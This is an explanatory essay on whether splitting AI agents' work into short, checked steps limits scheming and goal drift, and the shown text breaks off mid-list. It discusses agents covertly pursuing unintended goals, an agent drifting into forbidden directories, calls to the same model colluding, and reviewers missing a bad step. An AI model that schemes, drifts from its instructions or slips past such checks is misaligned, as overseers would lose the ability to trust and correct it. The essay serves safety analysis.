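# Does splitting AI agents' work into short, checked steps limit hidden long-term goals?

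## What task splitting is and what a hidden long-term goal would need

Task splitting, which developers also call chunking or decomposition, is the practice of dividing an AI agent's job into short pieces and giving each piece to a separate model call or session. An AI agent here is a language model that uses software tools in a loop until it finishes a job. Businesses split work mostly for reliability and cost, and many of them review each piece before using it. This practice is relevant to AI safety because it might also make it harder for an agent to pursue a goal that its developers and users don't know about, or to drift from the task they gave it.

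### One insurance claim, done two ways

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle small food-spoilage claims. It gives the example of a homeowner in Adelaide who files an online claim for AUD 250 worth of food that went bad after a storm cut the power for 20 hours.

Without task splitting, a developer gives one agent the claim, the policy, a weather database and the customer's history, and tells it to settle the claim. In one long run, the model reads the policy, looks up the storm, looks for signs of fraud, works out a payout and writes the file note.

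Even this run consists of many calls. A call is one request to a model and the response it returns. The text a model can see when it produces a response is its context. By default, the interface to Anthropic's Claude models is stateless, so the developer's software sends the full conversation so far with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. (A newer beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while, which mostly changes who stores the text.) So when the agent gets to the payout, it has the storm data only because the software included the earlier lookup in the request. The interface would even accept "earlier replies" from the model that the developer had written by hand.

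The harness is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tools and decides what happens next. A session is a connected run of calls that share a context or a log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the session is an append-only log of everything that happened, stored outside both the harness and the model's context. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The log is one kind of persistent state, which is anything that outlasts a call and can influence a later one. Notes, memory, code and files are other kinds. When a context grows too long, the harness can also replace it with a summary and carry on. Engineers call this compaction.

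Nemo splits the work on a claim among seven agents. A planner starts the workflow, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Four more handle coverage, weather, fraud and the payout amount, and an audit agent writes a summary for a human, who decides whether to pay. If every agent except the cyber agent makes one call, the claim takes six calls. The weather call might receive only a date and a location, and return "storm confirmed". The payout call might receive that answer and the policy limit, and return a number.

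The long run may well have used more than six calls. The two versions differ in how much the harness carries from each call to the next, which is the whole history in one and a handful of fields in the other.

### Length, fresh context and checking

Splitting might make agents safer through any of three features: the pieces are short, so little happens inside each one; each piece starts from a fresh context, without the earlier reasoning; and something other than the agent that did the work checks the result. Nemo-style systems tend to combine these features, which makes it easy to credit one with another's effect.

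Splitting a task into short steps doesn't by itself limit the context each step receives or ensure that anyone checks the work. Suppose the harness pasted the entire transcript into each of the six calls and no human reviewed the output. The steps would still be short, but the last call would receive everything the long run would have had in its context. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes the basic pattern, "prompt chaining", as a sequence of calls in which each works on the previous one's output. Developers can add checks between the steps, but the definition doesn't require them.

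Work done in a fresh context does not have to be short. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes sub-agents that begin with a clean context, use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) or more, and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Another Anthropic design has fresh contexts and a check, but runs for several hours while a planner, a generator and an evaluator build software and pass structured files between sessions.

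Work can be checked without being split into steps. One long run can pause for a person's approval before it makes a payment, or an auditor can read the log afterwards. The system also doesn't necessarily involve a person. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025.

A check may also be only partly independent. The human at the end of the Nemo workflow receives a summary that an AI agent wrote. If the checker is a second call to the same model, it has a different context but the same training, and how much the shared training matters depends on where a hidden goal would be located.

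### Scheming and goal drift

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal that developers or users did not intend. This definition follows *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), under which a system is scheming only if its objectives differ from the intended ones, it actively conceals those objectives, and it carries out multi-step plans to achieve them. A claims agent would be scheming if it inflated payouts for some purpose of its own, and only when it expected nobody to check the file. An agent that openly inflated every payout would be misaligned but not scheming.

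Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used "scheming" more narrowly, for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model has to understand that it is in training, treat good performance as a route to power, and have goals that reach beyond the "episode", roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense therefore has a long horizon by definition. Balesni and colleagues deliberately widened the term to cover scheming that first arises during deployment, from material in the context. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) is looser still, defining scheming as covert misalignment and using "scheming-related" for behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical treatment, splits the term into claims that each need their own evidence, about whether a system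 has divergent goals, whether it would pursue them autonomously, and whether it knows they diverge and uses subterfuge.

A hidden long-term goal is an aim that an agent pursues across many steps without its developers or users knowing. Much deception would not require such a goal. For example, a model could falsify a result and cover it up within a single call, and no way of splitting the task would interrupt that.

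Goal drift is a different kind of failure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and they distinguish it from deliberate deception. In their example, a coding agent allowed to change only certain files respects the limit at first, then gradually moves into forbidden directories, which can happen without any plan to do so. Drift also differs from incompetence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes cases where actions become less correct from cases where the objective silently shifts, and names compaction as one way the objective can shift.

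*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task because it gives too much weight to its job of admitting only answers beyond doubt. The insurance equivalent would be a fraud step that repeatedly sends back an honest AUD 250 claim, pursuing a narrow subgoal that task splitting gave it.

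Drift and scheming also respond differently as agents get better at holding on to a goal. Steadier agents will drift less, but they will also be better able to keep a bad goal, which a scheme that runs over many steps requires. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) observes that agents' inability to hold on to a goal over long contexts currently mitigates the risk of deception. What Arike and colleagues call intrinsification falls between drift and scheming. An agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end, so what began as drift becomes an unintended goal, whether or not the agent conceals it.

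### Where a goal can sit

A goal can be stored in the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training and used in every call to the same model. It can also be in the current context, put there by an instruction, a document or the model's own earlier reasoning, or in persistent state, such as a notes file or a memory entry. Claude playing Pokémon is a harmless example of goals kept in persistent state. According to Anthropic, the model keeps notes on its objectives, such as how many levels a creature still has to gain, and reads them after a context reset to pick up where it left off.

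Of the three, splitting directly affects only the context. If the coverage call has formed an odd aim, a fresh weather call will not share it unless it appears in the coverage call's output. The weights don't change, since all six calls use the same model.

Persistent state is the difficult requirement, because splitting work tends to create a need for it. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", so agents need some way to carry information between sessions. Developers use to-do lists, progress notes and shared files for this. The more thoroughly they clear the context, the more the job depends on what they store outside it.

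Balesni and colleagues expect the most worrying schemers to have goals that stay consistent across interactions, probably because the weights encode them. They argue that without this consistency, the threat stays local to particular deployments and is easier to deal with. If they are right, task splitting directly affects mainly this milder threat.

### What a hidden goal needs in order to succeed

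To advance an unintended goal over many steps, an agent needs continuity between the steps, opportunities to act on the goal, and checks that fail to stop it.

For a hidden goal to continue across steps, the aim has to reach the later steps, and many plans also need a record of their progress to reach them. The model's weights can carry the aim. But weights don't ordinarily change between calls, so they can't record that an earlier call planted a false entry in a customer's file. That record has to pass through context or persistent state. Some plans don't need a record. For example, a model that has learned to approve claims from one suburb without proper checks can do so in every call, with no coordination between calls.

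Opportunity depends on what a step can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, divides the relevant features of a deployment into criticality (how important the systems are that the AI interacts with), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do). A weather call that can only read a database has very little of any of these. Splitting often comes with tight permissions, but the two are separate choices. For example, Anthropic's managed agents keep access credentials out of reach of the environment where Claude's code runs, however long the job is.

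The checks that would have stopped the plan then have to fail. A reviewer can miss a bad step, or each step can look fine to a reviewer who never sees the steps together.

Other accounts carve this up differently. The evaluation organisation METR, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, uses means, motive and opportunity, and counts safeguards under opportunity. Keeping the two apart is useful here, because a developer can narrow what a step is able to do without anybody checking it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, score misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiply the scores, so that the total is high only when all of them are. Balesni and colleagues also multiply, but with probabilities:

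P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will)

Splitting mainly reduces the last factor. It might also lower the first a little, if a model that sees only a date and a location can't work out enough about its situation to plan anything. The middle factor depends largely on training, and dividing an insurance claim into steps doesn't change what the model learned there. Because the factors multiply, a large reduction in the last one is useful even if the others barely change.

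### Incidental safeguards

If task splitting limits hidden goals, it is an incidental safeguard, meaning a practice that people adopt for other reasons and that happens to reduce a risk. Anthropic says that prompt chaining is meant to improve accuracy by making each call an easier task, and that it keeps contexts small because models recall information less reliably as the context fills up. Allianz wanted to settle claims faster and give staff more time for complex ones. It deliberately leaves the payout decision in Nemo to a human, but its reasons are trust, fairness and sound governance, none of which concerns covert plans.

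An incidental safeguard lasts only as long as the original reason for it. Anthropic once added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the engineers concluded that the resets had become "dead weight". That was a sensible engineering judgement, but the resets also happened to clear the context. An incidental safeguard is also unlikely to have faced a serious attack. Balesni and colleagues want developers who rely on control measures to show, through extensive adversarial testing, that the measures hold even when the AI tries to subvert them, but a team that split its workflow to save money has had no particular reason to do that testing.

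There are three main positions on how much protection splitting gives:

- Short, checked steps leave little room for a hidden plan, because no single step has enough time, information or freedom from review to advance one very far.
- A goal learned in training survives any division of the work, because every call to the model runs on the same weights.
- Memory and stored state restore the long horizon, because steps that contribute to one job have to pass information along, and a plan can travel by the same route.

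## How businesses split agent work, and how long the steps are becoming

How much task splitting protects depends partly on how many businesses do it, how short they keep the steps and whether they continue. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of current practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers conducted 20 case studies, based on interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with engineers, and collected 306 online survey responses from people building agents. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about systems already in production or in a pilot.

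Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs for at most about ten steps before a person intervenes (the abstract has "at most 10", the body "fewer than 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers also laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It has some freedom in how it does each task, but it can't change the order or the objectives. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with strict automated tests on the results.

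Unlike in the insurance example, Pan and colleagues count each action an agent takes between two human interventions as a step, so steps needn't be separate pieces of a job with separate contexts. An agent could take eight steps, wait for approval, and take eight more with everything from the first eight still in its context. The 68% figure is therefore evidence that runs are short and that people look at them, but it doesn't show how often agents start afresh. Fixed workflows can also be long, since some of the pipelines in the case studies had more than 20 subtasks.

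The sample is also small and not random. With 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers found their first case studies through their own professional network and widened the search from there. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and companies chose whether to take part. Pan and colleagues describe their findings as a picture of leading-edge practice, which seems right. The findings also date from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

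### Why teams keep the steps short

The interviewed teams gave three reasons for limiting steps: the complexity of the problem, plans that may differ between runs of the same job, and latency (how long the user waits). Latency can't be the main reason for most teams, because two thirds of the surveyed systems may take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 case-study systems have to answer in real time.

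Reliability is a more likely reason for these limits. Asked about development challenges, 38% of respondents put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade some capability for control, because control lets them get reliable results from models that are not reliable enough on their own. Research prototypes run for many more steps, and developers seem to limit them before deployment.

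Unreliable models lead to short runs because the chance of at least one mistake grows with every step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It will finish ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. A manager who accepts one ruined run in ten will want the work checked after about ten steps. If a better model makes one mistake per thousand steps, the same manager can wait for about 105. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they can run for longer than this, but a limit that a business sets for reliability will still loosen as models improve. The calculation counts only visible mistakes, so it would give the same result for a model with a hidden goal if that model made equally few of them.

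Splitting can also save money, because a team can send simple subtasks to a small, cheap model and keep the expensive one for hard reasoning. Of the 22 deployed systems with survey data on this, 59% use more than one model. Those systems don't fit the assumption, in the argument about goals in the weights, that every call goes to the same model. But the teams mixed models to cut costs, to handle speech or chemistry, or to keep an old workflow running after an upgrade, not to limit how much information any one model received.

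The main commercial pressure against splitting work into short, checked steps is the cost of having people check them. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running even the strongest models costs a negligible amount compared with expert labour. Respondents had built agents mostly to raise productivity (80%) and to cut the hours people spend on tasks (72%), so having an expert approve every fifth step reduces the saving that justified the agent.

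Defending against a model with aims of its own is hardly a factor in how businesses split agent work. The interviewed teams, who run these systems, said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. They said they get security implicitly from choices such as giving an agent read-only access, which makes it an incidental safeguard.

### The longest runs are getting longer

Anthropic has better data on its coding agent, Claude Code, than any survey provides. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the length of Claude Code's "turns". A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45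 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work after the holidays. The newsletter Latent Space describes the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

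Almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so these figures don't show that agent work in general was getting longer. Individual users may still have been letting Claude run for longer than before, because new users tend to give it less latitude and a large influx of them can hold the median down. For hidden goals, the longest turns matter more than the median. Out of a million turns, a thousand would have run for more than 45 minutes, and a model with a harmful aim might need only one of them.

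The rise was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone had driven it. Anthropic thinks that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If there is an overhang, steps could keep getting longer for some time even without better models.

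Minutes are an awkward measure of how much an agent does, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and an agent that hands parts of a job to sub-agents gets more done per minute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead counts actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and some led to more than a hundred. A typical session had about four prompts.

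Ten actions is the average of a wide spread in Claude Code, whereas ten steps was the upper limit for most of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues. A prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and a prompt from an expert about twelve. When users kept nearly all the decisions about execution, Claude took about eight actions per turn, and when Claude made nearly all the planning decisions, it took about sixteen. People who know the work well seem to supervise in bigger pieces, as one would expect if they are better at saying what they want and at noticing when they haven't got it.

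Both of Anthropic's datasets on Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. The company says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that it has not yet developed a way to measure such use. The longest unattended runs are likely to be non-interactive, so the published figures probably understate their length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of coding-agent labour for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. This doesn't prove that any single run got longer, because researchers often have several agents working at once. But each hour of agent work now gets a smaller share of human attention, and this could happen at a business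 even if the length of its steps stayed the same.

### What models can do is a different measurement

The best-known numbers on long agent tasks come from METR, and people often misread them as the length of time an agent can work alone. A time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is a measure of difficulty. METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do the tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

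log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The constants a and b differ from model to model. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero, where the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4 to the power 1/b. METR publishes both horizons. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. An insurer deciding whether to let an agent settle claims without review would care about the horizon at a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

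A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions. Anthropic draws the same distinction between task length and running time when it discusses its turn data. Those data record elapsed time in a live product, where Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt, whereas METR's runs involve no human interaction and have no real consequences.

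The horizon, which measures ability, has grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

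The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the exact values. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate came from a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) had enlarged in January. Only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling therefore doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

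METR counts work as a long task only if it is connected and people can't trivially divide it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because each problem could go to a separate model call. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Rising time horizons therefore mean that models are getting better at the jobs that are hardest to split into isolated steps. As businesses start giving agents such jobs, they will find it harder to keep the steps short and the contexts separate, whatever they think about safety.

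OpenAI's November figures are closer to practice because they cover tasks that researchers actually gave to agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finished these tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

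These rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still did not finish most of the longer tasks alone. The September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers the November figures, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are still central to AI development. That claim is fair given these figures.

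*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a METR-style time horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam reconstructs for the best models of September 2026 from their scores on a general capability index. At 80% reliability, the reconstructed horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes of human work for OpenAI and nine for Google.

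Naam is partly criticizing an extrapolation that METR did not make, and METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria, and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when somebody judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. So the disagreement is smaller than Naam's title suggests. The workplace figures are the better guide to how long a step managers in ordinary businesses will accept this year, while METR's trend better explains why they may accept longer ones next year.

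### How a safeguard disappears

Anthropic needed context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the clearest case so far of a developer dropping a form of splitting because models got better. METR added the two models to its charts less than three months apart, which suggests how quickly the reason for a safeguard can disappear.

Anthropic concludes from this that, generally, a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do on its own, and that those assumptions become outdated. Much of the splitting that Pan and colleagues found rests on such assumptions. If a team caps its agent at ten steps because the agent tends to go wrong after that, the cap will eventually become unnecessary, and good engineers will check for when it does.

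The same engineers treated a security problem differently. They wanted to stop an attacker from tricking Claude into misusing access credentials. They could have given Claude only narrow credentials, but they noted that this assumes there are things Claude can't do with limited access, and Claude keeps getting smarter. So they kept the credentials out of reach of Claude's code altogether. A better model is no reason to undo that. This time the engineers had an adversary in mind, so they asked whether the protection would hold with a more capable model.

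*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that splitting work still improves results. In its system, a manager agent defines one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. After each round, the harness discards the executor's working history and keeps only the task record and the audit reports. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the pass rate on WeaveBench, a test of long computer tasks, was 80.7%, compared with 51.8% for the same model in an ordinary Claude Code harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was smaller, from 69.7% to 77.2%.

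Ma and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than the one that made Anthropic's resets unnecessary. Its success rate on 34 desktop tasks rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. So fresh contexts can stop being useful for one purpose, such as keeping a model from rushing, and still be useful for another, such as keeping errors in one part of a job from spreading to the next. But the experiment changed the contexts, the planning and the auditing at once, so it can't show which of them produced the gain. A developer might later find that most of the gain came from the auditor and drop the rest. The executor's subtasks also aren't necessarily short, since each can involve many cycles of planning and acting.

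Businesses are also slow to change workflows that already work, which helps preserve splitting. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found that a newer model broke workflows they had tuned to the old one, and one team kept legacy models running alongside the new ones for that reason. A company in that position won't rebuild its claims process every time a lab announces a new model. But the businesses that do rebuild quickly will tend to use the most capable agents, for which losing a safeguard would matter most.

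### What would make each forecast right

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may "endure as a deliberate design principle" and need not be a temporary constraint that better models will remove. The history of the context resets points the other way. Which forecast comes true depends mostly on why businesses pay for checks. A purely commercial calculation would keep a check as long as

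error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

For the AUD 250 spoiled-food claim, suppose that a review costs AUD 5 of staff time and catches nine errors in ten, and that a wrong decision costs the insurer AUD 250. The review then saves money only if more than about 2.2% of decisions are wrong. Once the agent's error rate falls below that, a manager who considers only this calculation will drop the review or keep it for larger claims.

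If most businesses reason like this, they will use short, checked steps less as models improve, starting with work where errors are easy to see. Coding is the obvious candidate, because compilers and test suites quickly show whether something works. Feedback is slower in insurance, where the team with the insurance-approval agent told Pan and colleagues that it gets feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. A company that doesn't know its error rate can't tell when the rate has fallen below 2.2%, and will probably keep the reviewer for longer than the calculation requires.

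Pan and colleagues can be right over the long run only if at least some of the reasons for human review remain once the errors are gone. They say that people currently make up for poor automatic evaluation and supply knowledge of the field. The latest results suggest that this need will not disappear soon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. But shortcomings like these tend to shrink, and a design principle that rests on them will hold only while they last.

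Reasons for keeping a person involved would last longer if they didn't depend on error rates. A law might require a person to make certain decisions, or customers might insist on it. Allianz already keeps a human in charge of Nemo's payouts for the sake of trust and fairness. But few survey respondents ranked governance or compliance first, so the survey only weakly supports expecting this everywhere. A serious incident could quickly change those priorities.

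Both forecasts could come true, and this seems the most likely outcome. People can stay involved while the steps get longer. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that experienced users move towards watching the work and stepping in when necessary. An insurer that followed this advice could keep a person responsible for every claim and still let an agent work for an hour before that person looked at anything. Checks can also continue without people doing them. About half of the respondents who described their evaluation methods already use a model as a judge, and the auditor that Ma and colleagues built is also a model.

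Repeating the survey would help to show which of these is happening, especially with an added question about how much context an agent keeps after each intervention. A fall in the share of systems that stop within ten steps would be evidence of fading, as would a rise in the length of Claude Code's median turn after years near 45 seconds.

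## The case that short, checked steps leave little room for a hidden plan

People proposed splitting work as a safety measure years before language-model agents existed. The research non-profit Ought called the idea factored cognition. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes it as breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces that need almost no context, so that someone can supervise each piece without knowing the whole problem. Ought first tried this on people, in an experiment published in January 2020. Each participant saw one step of a structured argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could still reject some of the invalid arguments, because arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible on their own.

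In 2022, Ought argued that AI systems should be safer if developers train them on process, judging whether each step is sensible, rather than on outcomes, rewarding whatever produces good final results. To find out whether iron supplements help, a process-based system might search for papers, check whether each one reports a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A system trained on outcomes has an incentive to make its results look good, even by deceiving the people who measure them. Rewarding only sensible steps removes that incentive, which Ought called "safety by construction". Ought added that a model is most likely to end up with a hidden goal if it can build up extensive knowledge that people can't follow, and that limiting its computation and memory lowers the risk.

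Businesses that split work today mostly adopt only half of this approach. They divide a job among calls to a model, but a lab has already trained that model, often by rewarding good final results.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler arrived at a similar design by asking what AI systems are for. In a recorded talk, he described them as providing services, which means doing something someone wants with limited time and resources (EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2018). Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used this to answer a standard argument for expecting dangerous AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything it might pursue later. Drexler pointed out that this argument works only if the goal concerns the future. Google's translation system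 has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Planning for survival would waste effort on a task of limited scope and duration, and developers can train that waste away by optimising the system for the task.

If Drexler is right, short tasks reduce the chance that a model will scheme at all, which is the middle factor in the formula from Balesni and colleagues. The argument works best for a model that developers trained on one narrow task. An insurer's weather lookup probably goes to a general-purpose model that developers trained on many other things first, rather than only to look up storms efficiently.

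Drexler also considered when several AI systems could conspire. Collusion is harder if it needs many participants and a single defector can ruin it. It is also harder if the participants have different histories and objectives, and if each makes one decision without seeing most of what the others do. Fresh calls that receive only the facts for their own task meet this last condition. But calls to the same model are about as similar as participants can be, and Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier.

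In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler proposes limiting the authority and resources of AI systems that take action, but not their capabilities. He accepts that models can behave in goal-directed ways, partly because they learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive and gain power. He now claims only that there are ways to build capable systems that keep them bounded and steerable, not that such systems are automatically safe. This is easier to defend than a claim that ordinary business workflows already keep them bounded and steerable.

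### Whether agents would stay readable

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, applied similar reasoning to language-model agents. In these agents, each model call does something a person can understand and passes on its result in a form a person can read. He guessed that, for a given level of ability, the world is safer if more of that ability comes from how developers arrange the calls and less from what happens inside a large model. He argued that smaller models are less likely to deceive the people who train them, that people can oversee such a system more easily, and that developers have less to gain from training on outcomes. He held this view tentatively, and discouraged people from speeding up agent development as a way to improve safety.

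Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, doubted that agents would stay like this. Habryka expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end training, in which developers put the whole system in complicated environments and adjust it to get better results, regardless of how this changes the individual steps. Habryka thought the resulting system would be hard to audit. Habryka also knew of no tasks, except contrived ones, on which handing subproblems to separate processes worked better than a well-written prompt. When another participant suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, Habryka agreed that it was a good example but still expected labs to rely mainly on training.

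Christiano replied that end-to-end optimisation would probably make only a marginal difference to how well agents work. He also saw about a 50% chance that splitting a task and hiding context between the pieces would obviously improve performance, by about as much as letting a model reason in writing does. Ought had already conceded part of Habryka's point in 2022, when it wrote that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end, and that structured systems had lost to end-to-end training in computer vision and language processing.

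Habryka has turned out to be mostly right about training. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the leading labs have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to make models better at long problems and at using tools. Christiano was closer to right about how agents would look from the outside. Agents still write out reasoning that people can read, use tools made for people, and hand work to sub-agents with fresh contexts. The 29-point gain that Ma and colleagues measured is large enough to support Christiano's forecast if fresh contexts caused most of it.

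The usual arrangement in 2026 is therefore a powerful model, trained end to end, working inside a readable workflow. Neither of them was defending this mixture, and it weakens Christiano's argument, which depended on getting more from the workflow so that the model could be smaller.

A 2023 experiment supports each of them on a different point. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues gave one of Anthropic's models 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. They had the model either reason in ordinary prose, write subquestions and answer them in the same context, or answer each subquestion in a fresh context. They also tested how far accuracy fell when something in the prompt biased the model, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

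| Method | Accuracy | Change when the prompt is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

Splitting the question into subquestions did not reduce the bias when the model could still see the whole prompt. Answering each subquestion in a fresh context reduced it by about two thirds, because a prompt containing only "How big is an average Great Dane?" leaves out the user's hint about the answer. Accuracy also fell by about four points, which fits Habryka's doubts about performance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had put the bias in the prompt, where splitting could remove it, but a bias in the model's weights would affect every subquestion.

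### How MAKER works

Splitting also creates more places for a job to go wrong. In an early test, EleutherAI, a research group, asked GPT-3 to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. Using separate queries for the inner functions raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% with one level of nesting. With three levels, accuracy using separate queries was 0.9%, because one mistake anywhere ruins the answer.

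*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system can correct such mistakes if the steps are small enough. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is 1,048,575. The best reasoning models at the time could usually write out a solution for five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

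MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The harness sends a fresh call the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The call receives nothing else about the game so far.
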